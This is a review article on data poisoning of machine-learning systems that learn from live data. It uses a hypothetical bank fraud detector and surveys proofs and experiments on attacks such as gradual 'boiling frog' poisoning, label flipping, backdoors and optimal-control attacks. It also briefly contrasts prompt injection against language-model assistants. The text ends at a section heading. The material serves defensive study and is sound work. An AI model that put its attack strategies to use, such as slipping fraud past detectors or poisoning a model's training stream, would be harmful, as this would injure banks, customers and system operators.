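# Poisoning of AI systems that learn from live data, and the standards being written against it

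## How models learn from live data and how that data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, changes or removes a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of past examples, so anyone who controls enough of the examples has some control over the outputs. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four countries, starts from the premise that whoever can alter the data can alter the system's decision logic.

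The earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It targeted a program that derived signatures of computer worms from suspicious network traffic. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both systems learned from material that outsiders could send them.

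Many more systems now learn from sensor readings, transactions, network traffic or operating records that keep arriving after deployment. A live data pipeline collects, moves, cleans and labels this data, then passes it to a model for learning. Each step is a possible entry point for an attacker. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their policies from live traffic, counts that traffic as part of the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can reach a system.

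### Training once, retraining and online learning

In the simplest arrangement, engineers train a model once on a fixed dataset, test it and deploy it, and its parameters don't change afterward. To poison the model, an attacker has to reach the data before that training run.

Periodic retraining means training a model again at intervals on recent data. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a detector, modelled on one at the payment company Worldline, that usually retrains at the end of each day. The bank detectors that Paladini, Monti and colleagues study in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* retrain every one or two weeks. Each run gives an attacker another opportunity to influence the model, but the defender has a little time to respond because a bad record doesn't affect the model until the next run.

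Online learning removes that interval. The system updates the model after each new item or small batch, adjusting it slightly to reduce the error on that data. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) analyses a setting in which an attacker intercepts each batch and changes its labels before the model learns from it. The attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust the next batch, but planning well requires forecasting both the coming data and the model's reaction to them.

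Systems also differ in how long old data count. A sliding window keeps the latest items and drops everything older, while a fading memory reduces the weight of each item as it ages. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses both to measure a model's performance on a stream, and training can use them too. Paladini and colleagues gave each transaction the weight e^(−t/4380), where t is its age in hours. A week-old transaction therefore counts for about 96% as much as a new one, and a half-year-old transaction for about 37%. This weighting lets a detector follow its customers' changing habits. It also gives more influence to whoever supplied the newest data, although poison loses influence as it ages if the attacker stops supplying it.

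### A fraud detector, from payment to model

A hypothetical bank retrains its fraud detector every Sunday night on recent payments. The parts of this example are based on systems that Dal Pozzolo et al. and Paladini et al. describe.

Collection begins when a customer orders a payment. The bank records a few raw values: the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the network address of the customer's device. It refuses obvious frauds using automatic checks on the PIN and balance and a few hand-written blocking rules, then authorises the other payments. At this stage, an ordinary criminal with a customer's stolen password is best placed to alter the data. A criminal who has tricked a customer with a fake website, or infected their phone with a banking trojan, can send payments in the customer's name, and each one becomes a record in the bank's database. The criminal can choose the amount,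 time and number of these payments without breaking into the bank.

The bank's software then cleans the records, discarding duplicates and malformed entries, and computes features, the quantities that the model takes as input. Many features summarise a customer's history, such as average weekly spending or the hours since the last payment to the same account. A criminal cannot set these summaries directly, but they draw on every past payment that the bank counts as genuine, including undetected frauds, so a few successful frauds raise the baseline for the next one even before the model retrains. An employee with write access, an intruder who has compromised the system, or a supplier of data could do more by changing stored records in bulk. *AI Data Poisoning*, an article in the journal of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), lists the same three routes.

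Labelling marks each payment as "fraud" or "genuine". Investigators phone customers about the most suspicious payments and record what they learn. Other customers dispute strange entries on their statements. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that after a set number of days without a dispute, the system treats every remaining payment as genuine and adds it to the training set. This default is the pipeline's weak point, because a fraud that the detector misses and the customer overlooks becomes an example of honest behaviour without the criminal having to touch a label. Cruder tampering is also possible. A corrupt investigator could close real frauds as false alarms, and a group of customers could dispute payments they had actually made.

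On Sunday night, a training job trains a new model on the labelled records. The bank's data engineers, the company that hosts the job, and anyone who has taken over their accounts could replace or edit the training file. They could also edit the trained model's parameters, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a separate attack called model poisoning.

When the new model starts scoring payments on Monday, its scores determine which ones investigators examine, and therefore which ones get a prompt and reliable label for the next round of training. Meanwhile the criminal tries again. In the attack that Paladini and colleagues devised, the criminal studies a victim's spending, drafts a transfer, tests it on a home-made imitation of the bank's detector, lowers the amount until the imitation accepts it, and then sends it. After the bank retrains its model, the criminal repeats the cycle with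 larger sums.

### Why live data is harder to protect than a fixed dataset

A team with a fixed dataset can spend months inspecting it. The team can then compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and check the hash before each use. A team can do little of this with a stream of live data.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for judging a card payment during processing at about a hundred milliseconds. Investigators can review payments afterwards, but they can follow up only a small number of alerts, while the card data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues contain more than 75 million online purchases over three years, or nearly 70,000 a day on average. Data are also hard to check outside banking. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of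 connected devices, notes that training sets are often too large for anyone to inspect item by item, and that systems learning from live streams lack the offline checkpoints at which a team would normally validate data.

Labels arrive late and unevenly. In the real card-fraud system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the operator had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days, and some cardholders reported frauds weeks afterwards. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that fraud labels still tend to arrive sooner than genuine ones, because the system confirms most genuine payments only when a fixed waiting period ends. On Sunday night, our invented bank must therefore decide how long to wait for disputes. Counting last week's undisputed payments as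 genuine would teach the model to treat some frauds as genuine, but waiting a month would mean the model learns from month-old data.

The bank also has no lasting clean copy of its data to fall back on. Experts can create a trusted dataset by inspecting transfers manually, as they did for the two sets of legitimate transfers that Paladini and colleagues used, which total more than a million. But this work is expensive, and the dataset becomes outdated as customers change their habits. A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the bank stored it, but not whether the customer or a thief ordered the payment.

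The hardest problem is that the model's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. When a bank approves, reviews or blocks a payment, it affects whether it will ever find out if the payment was fraudulent. Suppose that a bank approves some payments automatically and their labels have not yet arrived. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that everything the bank has observed so far could be the same whether all of those payments are honest or all are fraudulent. No procedure that relies on the observed data alone can therefore guarantee that the current risk is low. The bank also needs an assumption about how quickly fraud can change since its last checked labels, and Deng pairs such an assumption with randomly chosen audits. The proof concerns delayed labels and does not cover attackers, but an attacker who adapts quickly could make this assumption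 fail.

Some specialists doubt that poisoning matters much for fraud detection. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that outsiders generally cannot access the training set, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to change a model that learns from the enormous daily volume. The argument is strong when the attacker wants to ruin the detector for everybody, but weaker when the attacker targets a few accounts, because many of the model's features come from each customer's own history, where a handful of payments is a large share. Paladini and colleagues simulated attacks on just thirty of the more than 58,000 customers in their dataset.

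### What attackers want and what they can change

Researchers classify poisoning attacks by their goal. An availability attack makes a model worse overall. The 2008 attack on spam filters was of this type. The attackers wrote spam full of words that occur in legitimate email, and the filter learned from it to reject legitimate messages. An equivalent attack on the bank would flood its investigators with false alarms until they stopped following up alerts.

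A targeted attack changes the output on chosen cases while the rest looks normal. The criminal who wants the bank to accept transfers from certain stolen accounts has this goal. So does the attacker in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), who corrupts a plant's intrusion detector so that it overlooks one planned act of sabotage and otherwise works as before. (Vassilev and colleagues file attacks on such detectors under availability, which shows that the borders between the categories are not firm.)

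In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. A backdoored fraud detector might reliably catch ordinary fraud but approve any transfer that follows three small payments of specific amounts. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines ways to plant and conceal such behaviour in models that read sequences of bank transactions. The attacker must be able to place the trigger in the training data and later present it to the finished model.

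The means are a separate matter from the goal, and an attacker can combine several of them:

- Inserting records. Makers of antivirus software collect new programs continuously and retrain on them, so an attacker can submit disguised malware and hope that the pipeline files it as harmless.
- Altering readings. An attacker who controls a sensor in an industrial plant can shift its values during normal operation, so that the intrusion detector learns the shifted values as normal.
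- Flipping labels. In an experiment on insurance claims that *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports, flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%.
- Suppressing data. A trojan that hides a fraudulent transfer from the customer's online statement prevents the dispute, and with it the "fraud" label.
- Gradual poisoning, which shifts the model in steps small enough for each to pass as normal data. ISSA's hypothetical fraudster starts by paying bills at slightly raised amounts and moves on to real fraud as the model's range of normal behaviour widens.

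Control over labels makes a large difference. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) fed disguised malware into a detector's training set. The retrained detector missed more malware when the pipeline labelled the samples as harmless, but its performance stayed stable when the pipeline labelled them correctly. This attack therefore needs both a bad record and a labelling mistake by the pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker can shape the examples but has no control over their labels. The fraudster in our example formally has no such control either, since the bank assigns every label, but gets the wrong label by going unnoticed.

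### Faults, drift and inputs that only mislead

People often use "poisoning" to describe several other problems with live data. Asking whether the bad data changed the model itself clears up most of the confusion.

A thief who keeps a transfer small enough to slip past the detector is using evasion, which means misleading a finished model with a false or disguised input. The model makes a mistake, but its parameters don't change. If an investigator finds the transfer on Thursday and labels it as fraud, it doesn't poison the next model and may even improve the Sunday retraining. If nobody finds it and it enters the training set as genuine, the same transfer helps to form the next model and becomes poison. Paladini and colleagues build their attack on this double role. A false sensor reading can likewise trick a control system into opening a valve today, but it poisons a model only if the model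 later learns from it.

Prompt injection is usually closer to evasion than to poisoning. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them without any change to its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a separate class of attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "live data poisoning" more loosely, to include both a travel assistant that learns from manipulated user ratings and an assistant that fetches planted documents. Only the ratings case meets the test for poisoning, because the assistant's learned preferences shift. Retrieving a planted document does not change the model unless someone later adds the document to the training data.

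Poisoning requires intent as well as data that change the model. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees or a payment terminal with the wrong clock can spoil a retrained model as thoroughly as an attacker can, but such faults aren't poisoning because nobody meant to change the model. The distinction matters more for defence than for the immediate damage. Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker can choose when to send bad data and alter them after an engineer installs a filter.

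Concept drift is a real change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Customers travel in August, prices rise, criminals invent new schemes, and a good detector should learn these changes. Prati and de Faria use the term more narrowly, for a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and separate it from a change in how common each output is. If the number of frauds doubles in December but each fraud looks as it always did, the old decision rule may still be sound, even though the precision of its alerts will change. NSA and its partner agencies treat drift and maliciously modified data as different risks, but the two can look alike to whoever monitors the system. An attacker who changes the data gradually imitates drift on purpose, so a model that adapts readily to its customers will also adapt readily to the attacker. Telling drift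 from poisoning is a problem for experiments on detection.

### What a threat model contains

Whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Paladini and colleagues' threat model for bank fraud is unusually complete. The attacker wants the detector to accept fraudulent transfers from particular customers' accounts, and can choose the amount, time and number of transfers but cannot set the labels or the computed features.

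The authors classify attackers by their knowledge of six items: the model's features, its learning algorithm, its parameters, its training data, the victims' past transactions and the retraining schedule. A white-box attacker knows all six. A gray-box attacker knows the features, the retraining schedule and some of the victims' past transactions. A black-box attacker knows only some of the victims' past transactions. The authors concede that a white-box attack on a bank is hardly achievable and include it as a worst case. Even the weaker attackers need real bank transfers to build the imitation detector, and banks do not publish such data.

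Small changes to these assumptions can alter a result. An attacker who does not know when a plant's intrusion detector retrains has to inject false readings repeatedly, and each injection risks discovery. Dolejš and colleagues assume that attacker and defender extract similar features from a program, and they test only one round of poisoning, whereas a real pipeline would face many. The most important assumption for judging a defence is whether the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attacker does and plans around it, so a filter that stops earlier attacks may do little against an adaptive one.

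There are several kinds of evidence on poisoning, and none can replace the others. Mathematical analysis shows what an attacker with specified abilities can do to a simplified learning system. Experiments test attacks and defences on working models, usually with recorded data and a simulated attacker. Incident reports and field measurements are closer to real-world conditions but seldom reveal the whole pipeline. Surveys record what organisations say they fear and what they say they do.

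## What mathematical analysis shows about poisoning a data stream

An experiment can show that a particular attack works on a particular detector, but it can't rule out a better attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012) give this as their reason for relying on proofs in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, arguing that security depends on what could happen, while a test measures what happens on average. Proofs require a learning system simple enough to analyse, so researchers have mostly worked with running averages and linear classifiers. They have also usually assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the system updates itself.

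### The online update rule

Much of the analysis concerns online gradient descent, a standard method of online learning. The model is a list of parameters, w. At step t the system receives an item with features xₜ and label yₜ, and computes a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. It then adjusts the parameters:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ) + ∇Ω(wₜ))

The new parameters are the old ones minus a small step. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step the opposite way reduces the loss on the newest item. Ω penalizes large parameters, and its gradient pulls them back toward zero. The learning rate ηₜ scales the step. An attacker who chooses the item therefore strongly influences the direction of the step, while the learning rate limits how far one item can move the model.

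A running average is the simplest example. Suppose the model is a single estimate, c, of where the data lie, and the loss is half the squared distance from c to the new point x. Without the penalty Ω, the rule changes the estimate to c + η(x − c), which moves it a fraction η of the way toward each new point. If η stays fixed at 1/n, old points lose influence and the estimate reflects roughly the last n points. If η shrinks to one over the number of points so far, the estimate is the exact average of every point the system has received. An attacker can move the estimate much more easily when η is fixed.

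### Dragging a running average

Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that uses a running average as its centre and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of it. The detector updates the average with the points it accepts and discards the others. Engineers have used detectors of this kind on network traffic, wireless sensors and jet-engine vibrations. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A outside the boundary, and sends acceptable points that move the centre toward A. The best choice at each step is the point at distance r from the centre on the straight line to A, which is the furthest point in that direction that the detector will accept.

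Suppose every new point comes from the attacker. If the centre is the average of all points so far and began with n honest points, the attack points move it by r/(n+1), then r/(n+2), and so on, for a total of about r ln(1 + i/n) after i attack points. Nelson and Joseph first analysed this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov call the result surprisingly optimistic, since the number of points the attacker needs rises exponentially with the distance. But a detector that averages over all history also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in the data. With a fixed window of n points, each attack point moves the centre by r/n, so the movement never slows down.

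With n = 1,000, a shift of 3r takes 3,000 attack points against the fixed window and about 19,000 against the full history. For a shift of 5r the numbers are 5,000 and about 147,000. These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker supplies all the new data, and can add points but not change or delete stored ones.
- The attacker knows the algorithm, the radius and the current position of the centre.
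- The detector starts from n honest points, and its radius never changes.
- The attacker can produce a record with any combination of features. In real traffic, some combinations don't correspond to a valid message.
- To make room for a new point, the fixed-window detector subtracts one nth of its current average instead of removing its oldest record.

The last assumption affects the numbers. Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest record as similar because the attacker's progress is still roughly linear, but an ordinary sliding window is easier to move. At first, each attack point replaces an honest point behind the moving centre, and losing that honest point moves the centre further. Applying the update step by step gives a shift of about 1.7r after 1,000 attack points, instead of 1r, and 3r after about 1,700 points, instead of 3,000. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that removes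 the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the window. The attacker's progress was again linear, and it was faster than under the averaging rule when the data had many features.

Few attackers supply all the traffic. In a 2010 preprint of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov consider an attacker who supplies a share v of the points while honest points keep arriving around the original centre. Each attack point pushes the centre outward by r/n. Each honest point pulls it back by an average of 1/n of the current shift, so the pull grows as the centre moves further out. The two effects balance at a shift of rv/(1−v), and the attacker cannot push the average shift beyond this, however long the attack lasts.

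| Attacker's share of the points | Where the centre settles |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r from its original position |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r |
| 50% | 1r |
| 75% | 3r |

The limit is the same for a sliding window that drops its oldest record. A larger window delays the shift but doesn't reduce it. With n = 1,000 and a 10% share, the centre moves 95% of the way to its limit after about 3,300 points, about 330 of them from the attacker.

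The table assumes that honest points always enter the average, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for the small attacker shares at the top of the table but fails for the large ones at the bottom. Honest points lie within r of the original centre, so once the centre has moved by more than 2r, the detector rejects all of them and learns only from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a second version, in which the detector can reject honest points, but the operator restores a safe copy and suspends learning if the share of honest points rejected exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, an attacker who supplies 10% of the points can shift the centre by at most 0.12r on average. The operator must be able to tell promptly which rejected points were honest, which is difficult where labels arrive weeks late.

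In all these results, v is a share of the data in one particular average, so a few payments matter far more in a single customer's history than in a bank's daily volume.

### Choosing which records to change

Attacking a classifier is harder to plan, because the attacker must decide which items to change as well as how to change them. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) express this as an optimisation problem in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. In their setup, a linear classifier learns from a stream of items by online gradient descent. It adds up weighted features and chooses between two labels according to the sign of the total. The attacker knows the algorithm, its settings, any defences, and the full contents and order of the stream in advance, and may rewrite up to K items. The system forces each item into a fixed range of values, so the attacker cannot insert enormous numbers.

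The attacker's objective depends on how the victim uses the model. In the semi-online case, the victim deploys the model only after it has learned from the stream, so the attacker maximises f(w) for the final parameters w, where f could be the classifier's error rate. In the fully online case, the model makes decisions while it learns, as a tool for predicting share prices might, so the attacker maximises the sum of f(wₜ) over every step.

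Changing one item alters the next model, which alters the gradient for the item after that, and so on to the end of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri follow these effects with the chain rule from calculus, multiplying together the influence of each step on the next. This gives, for every item, the small change that would help the attacker most. Trying every possible set of K items would take far too long, so they search in three ways:

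- The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever item currently offers the largest gain.
- The Interval attack tries runs of K consecutive items and keeps the most damaging run.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack rewrites items at the beginning to teach the model a false rule, then rewrites others at regular intervals so that honest data don't correct it.

The attacks were tested on streams of 400 items from four datasets, including spam emails and images of handwritten digits. The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage in the semi-online case, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most in the fully online case. The attacks were highly effective except on a simple synthetic dataset. Flipping labels did less damage, as did an older attack that ignored the order of the data. The semi-online case was easier to attack, probably because the final model can depend heavily on a few items,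 whereas in the fully online case an attacker has to keep the model wrong for longer.

The best place in the stream to attack depended on how the learning rate changed. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream, because later updates gradually erase the influence of earlier items. When the rate fell quickly, attacks concentrated on the beginning and did more damage than under the other two schedules.

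This last finding differs from the result for the running average, where a shrinking learning rate protects the detector, because the attacks begin at different times. Nelson and Joseph's attacker arrives after n honest points, when each new point already has little weight. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can change the first items in the stream, which have the most weight, and later honest items then have too little weight to undo the damage. A shrinking learning rate therefore protects the model only if the early data are clean. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of many recent models instead of the latest one, so that no decision depends on a few items, but this is a conjecture they did not test.

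### Attacking without seeing future data

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models an attacker who, like anyone poisoning a live stream, does not know what data will arrive later. The attacker sees the current item, the data so far and the state of the model, and can replace the current item before the model learns from it. The attacker also knows the update rule, but not the probability distribution that generates the data.

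Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning a data stream as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to control rockets and chemical plants. The model is the system being controlled, and the poisoned items are the control inputs. The penalty at each step combines how far the model is from the attacker's goal with how much the attacker altered the item. The goal can be a particular set of parameters, any model far from a good one, or errors on chosen examples. The attacker minimises the expected total penalty, in which a discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives later steps less weight.

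One of their methods is model predictive control. The attacker estimates the distribution from the data so far, uses that estimate to simulate how the stream might continue, plans the best sequence of changes for it, and carries out only the first. When the next item arrives, the attacker updates the estimate and plans again. The other method, reinforcement learning, doesn't need a formula for the victim's update rule. A program learns by trial and error which change to make in each situation.

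Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who has to estimate the data distribution incurs a cost at most γCε/(1−γ)² higher than one who knows it. Here ε is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, and C is the largest possible cost of a single step. For a stream that draws at random from a finite list of records, they also prove that this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

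The proof is better evidence about the trend than about the size of the gap. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the limit 9,900Cε. No attacker's total cost can exceed 100C anyway, so the limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. For a list of 1,000 different records, the formula requires nearly 14 million observations to guarantee an ε that small with 95% confidence.

In practice the attackers needed far less. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a clairvoyant attacker who knew the entire stream. In a synthetic test where the victim sorted points into two clusters, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 with model predictive control and 1,256 for the clairvoyant. In ten further tests on real datasets, the attackers received 1,000 observations beforehand. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant in the seven tests where it could plan 80 steps ahead, and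 did worse in the three where limited computing time allowed only 20. The successful attackers made large changes early, at a high immediate cost, then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. An operator watching for unusual data would have the best chance of noticing such an attack near its start.

All of these streams came from a distribution that never changed. An attacker poisoning a bank's payment stream would have to estimate customers' habits as they changed, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

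### Attack strength and sudden failure

Margiotta and colleagues found in 2023 that when an attacker makes slightly larger changes to the data, the damage to a model's parameters grows slightly, but the damage to its decisions does not follow this gradual pattern. They used a teacher-student analysis, a method from statistical physics in which one model, the teacher, generates the correct labels and another, the student, learns from them. Because the researchers knew the teacher exactly, they could calculate how far an attack moves the student away from it.

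In their version, the attacker moves each label part of the way from the teacher's answer to a false one, and balances the benefit against the size of the change. A number C sets how heavily the size of the change counts against the benefit, and the strength of the attack is 1/C. A linear student that learns from very large batches settles at exactly 1/(C+1) of the distance from the teacher to the attacker's target. This fraction rises smoothly, from 0.33 at strength 0.5 to 0.5 at strength 1 and 0.67 at strength 2.

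Suppose the student has to choose between two classes and the attacker always wants the opposite answer. Below the halfway point, the student's output is weaker than the teacher's but has the same sign, so every decision is still correct. Above it, every sign is reversed, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero as the strength passes 1. In this idealised case, a bank that monitored only its model's accuracy would see no warning, even though the model's raw scores would have been shrinking toward zero.

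With small batches, the fall is more gradual, but the attack needs less strength. If the student learns from one item at a time, its average position reaches the halfway point at a strength of one third. The attacker can then fit each change to a single item, whereas a change shared across a large batch has to suit many items. Attackers who can tailor the change to every item keep this advantage at any batch size.

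The attack is much weaker if the attacker controls only a fraction ρ of each large batch, because the cost C effectively becomes C/ρ. At strength 1, an attacker who controls a tenth of the labels moves the student 9% of the way to the target, compared with 50% for an attacker who controls all of them. Honest data limit the attack much as they do in the running average.

Margiotta and colleagues also found that a greedy attacker, who plans only one step ahead, did almost as well as a clairvoyant one. Greedy attacks had barely worked in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups used the word for different strategies. Zhang's greedy attacker minimises the immediate cost and so has little reason to prepare for later steps. The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues gives the model's next state a large weight. This weight is set in advance to reflect how slowly the model learns,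 and if it is set correctly, the attacker needs to look only one step ahead.

A simple classifier and three image-recognition networks showed the same pattern in tests on pictures of digits and of cats and dogs. All four lost accuracy abruptly once the attack passed a critical strength. The tests used no defences, the attacker could change labels in every batch, and two of the networks updated only their final layer during the attack.

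### From simple models to deployed systems

Defenders can safely assume that an attacker is well informed, because a limit on damage that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. The assumption is less useful for judging how likely an attack is. Wang and Chaudhuri show what someone with a complete copy of the future stream could do, but a criminal who has to guess at a bank's model may achieve much less.

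The learning systems analysed are also far simpler than most deployed ones. A formula for a running average cannot predict how many false payments would corrupt a commercial fraud detector with hundreds of features and its own retraining schedule. Nearly all the calculations assume that items are independent and come from an unchanging source. Under real concept drift, the centre of the honest data moves, so there is no fixed point from which to measure the attacker's progress. Apart from the accept-or-reject rule in Kloft and Laskov's detector, the analyses also leave out how a model's decisions affect the data it later receives. In the bank example, this effect turns missed frauds into examples of honest behaviour.

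Recent theory relaxes some of these assumptions. The analyses of 2018 to 2023 mostly study particular attacks, and another attacker might find a better one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculate a ceiling on the damage from any attacker who watches the model and adapts. They assume that each item has a fixed probability of being the attacker's, and that the attacker must choose from a fixed set of permitted values. The ceiling applies to the average damage over a long run:

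average damage ≤ the largest possible value of [damage(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

Here θ is the current model, θ′ is the model after the next update, and λ is any function that assigns a number to each model. The maximum is over all models and all permitted attack values. The inequality holds because the λ terms cancel over time. Each model's number is added when the system arrives at that model and subtracted when it leaves. This leaves the average damage, which cannot exceed the maximum. The hard part is finding a λ that makes the ceiling low enough to be useful. Bose and colleagues do this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and leave more complex models to later work. They also use the ceiling to choose settings for the learning algorithm that trade some accuracy for resistance to poisoning.

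For a simple running average, a suitable λ is easy to find by hand. If the permitted values lie within r of the honest mean and the attacker supplies 10% of the items, the long-run average shift cannot exceed 0.10r, which is close to Kloft and Laskov's 0.11r. If the attacker supplies all the items, the limit is r, whereas in Kloft and Laskov's model such an attacker can move the centre as far as they like. Gradual poisoning depends on the permitted region moving with the average, as it does in their detector, so that each successful push makes a further one acceptable.

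Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model can still converge despite poisoning, meaning that its excess error eventually falls to zero. In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, without returning to the old ones. Hu and Duan study methods that fit each new dataset while penalising large departures from the previous model, which resembles periodic retraining when each run starts from the last model. They classify attacks by how often they occur, how much they change the data, and whether they push it in a consistent direction (a shift) or only add noise that averages to zero.

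| Tasks that the attacker poisons | Size of each change | Type of change | Can these methods guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Shift | Not in general |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Not in general |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Yes, with a suitable defence |
| A constant share | Bounded | Noise | Yes, with a suitable defence |

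The categories describe what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, so they don't match everyday usage. An attacker who poisons one task in a hundred forever counts as frequent, while one who poisons a thousand tasks and then stops counts as infrequent. "Bounded" changes can grow over time, as long as the attacker's budget for each task grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

The negative results have two causes. Large enough noise drowns out the useful information in the data. With a persistent shift, the system cannot statistically distinguish the attacker's changes from legitimate drift, so any setting strict enough to block the attack also blocks real learning. Hu and Duan prove that for some learning problems, no method of this penalising type can guarantee convergence. This is narrower than the claim in their abstract that no defence succeeds in these cases. The theorem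 does not cover other methods, such as those that store old examples or check data against an outside source.

Failure to converge can also be mild. A 10% attacker on the running average attacks frequently and shifts it in a consistent direction, and the average never returns to the honest centre while the attack lasts, but it stays within about 0.11r of that centre. Whether this is harmless depends on the attacker's goal. The shift could be enough for a thief whose payment lies just outside the accepted range, though not for one whose payment lies far outside it.

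## Experiments that poison learning systems

Experiments can test detectors and models far too complicated for the proofs to cover, but each result depends heavily on what the researchers let their simulated attacker know and change.

### Network traffic

A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with traffic to knock it offline, and an internet provider can try to detect the flood as it crosses the provider's network. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned such a detector, using traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs.

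The detector measures the traffic on each link every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day and the week, so four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that fits these directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Every week it relearns the directions from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

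The attacker controls some customers of one hub, or a router there, and plans to send a flood along a particular path through the network. During the training week, the attacker adds junk traffic to that path in uneven amounts. PCA then treats large swings on the path as normal variation, so the later flood leaves only a small remainder. The attacker can't delay or remove other people's traffic, or falsify the volume reports.

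In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that a detector trained on clean traffic missed 4% of simulated floods. One attacker could see only the traffic entering at the hub, and added the most junk when that link was already busy. With 4% extra traffic on the path, this doubled the share of missed floods, and with 10% extra it raised the share to 24%. Adding junk at random had less effect. In the 2009 tests, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, made the detector miss 38% of floods with 10% extra traffic and over 90% with about 30% extra. Rubinstein and colleagues call such knowledge unrealistic, and think an operator would probably notice that much junk.

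They also designed a gradual version called Boiling Frog. The attacker adds a little junk in the first week and more each week after. Each retraining accepts some of the junk as normal, which lets a larger amount through the next time. When the traffic volume rose by 5% from week to week, three weeks of poisoning gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector, according to the 2008 abstract. Kloft and Laskov analysed the same mechanism in a moving average.

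The evidence for the gradual attack is weaker than for the one-week attack. In the 2009 study, the researchers tested it on artificial weeks of traffic, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from week to week. They argue that steady traffic is easier for a detector, so a successful attack there is strong evidence of a flaw. That seems right about the detector, but the test doesn't establish whether the attack would work on the real network, where the attacker's small weekly increases would be mixed with much larger natural changes.

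The study's proposed defence is also called ANTIDOTE. Variance squares each deviation from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead searches for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation, the middle value of the points' distances from the centre. A minority of extreme points has little effect on a median. The researchers also changed the formula for the alarm threshold, because the remainders included more large values than the old formula assumed.

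Without an attack, ordinary PCA and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well. Under moderate poisoning, ordinary PCA did little better than random guessing, while Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE lost much less of its accuracy and protected nearly all paths through the network. However, they derived their strongest attack from the mathematics of ordinary PCA. An attacker who designed the junk traffic around ANTIDOTE's use of medians might do better against it.

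### Sensors in an industrial plant

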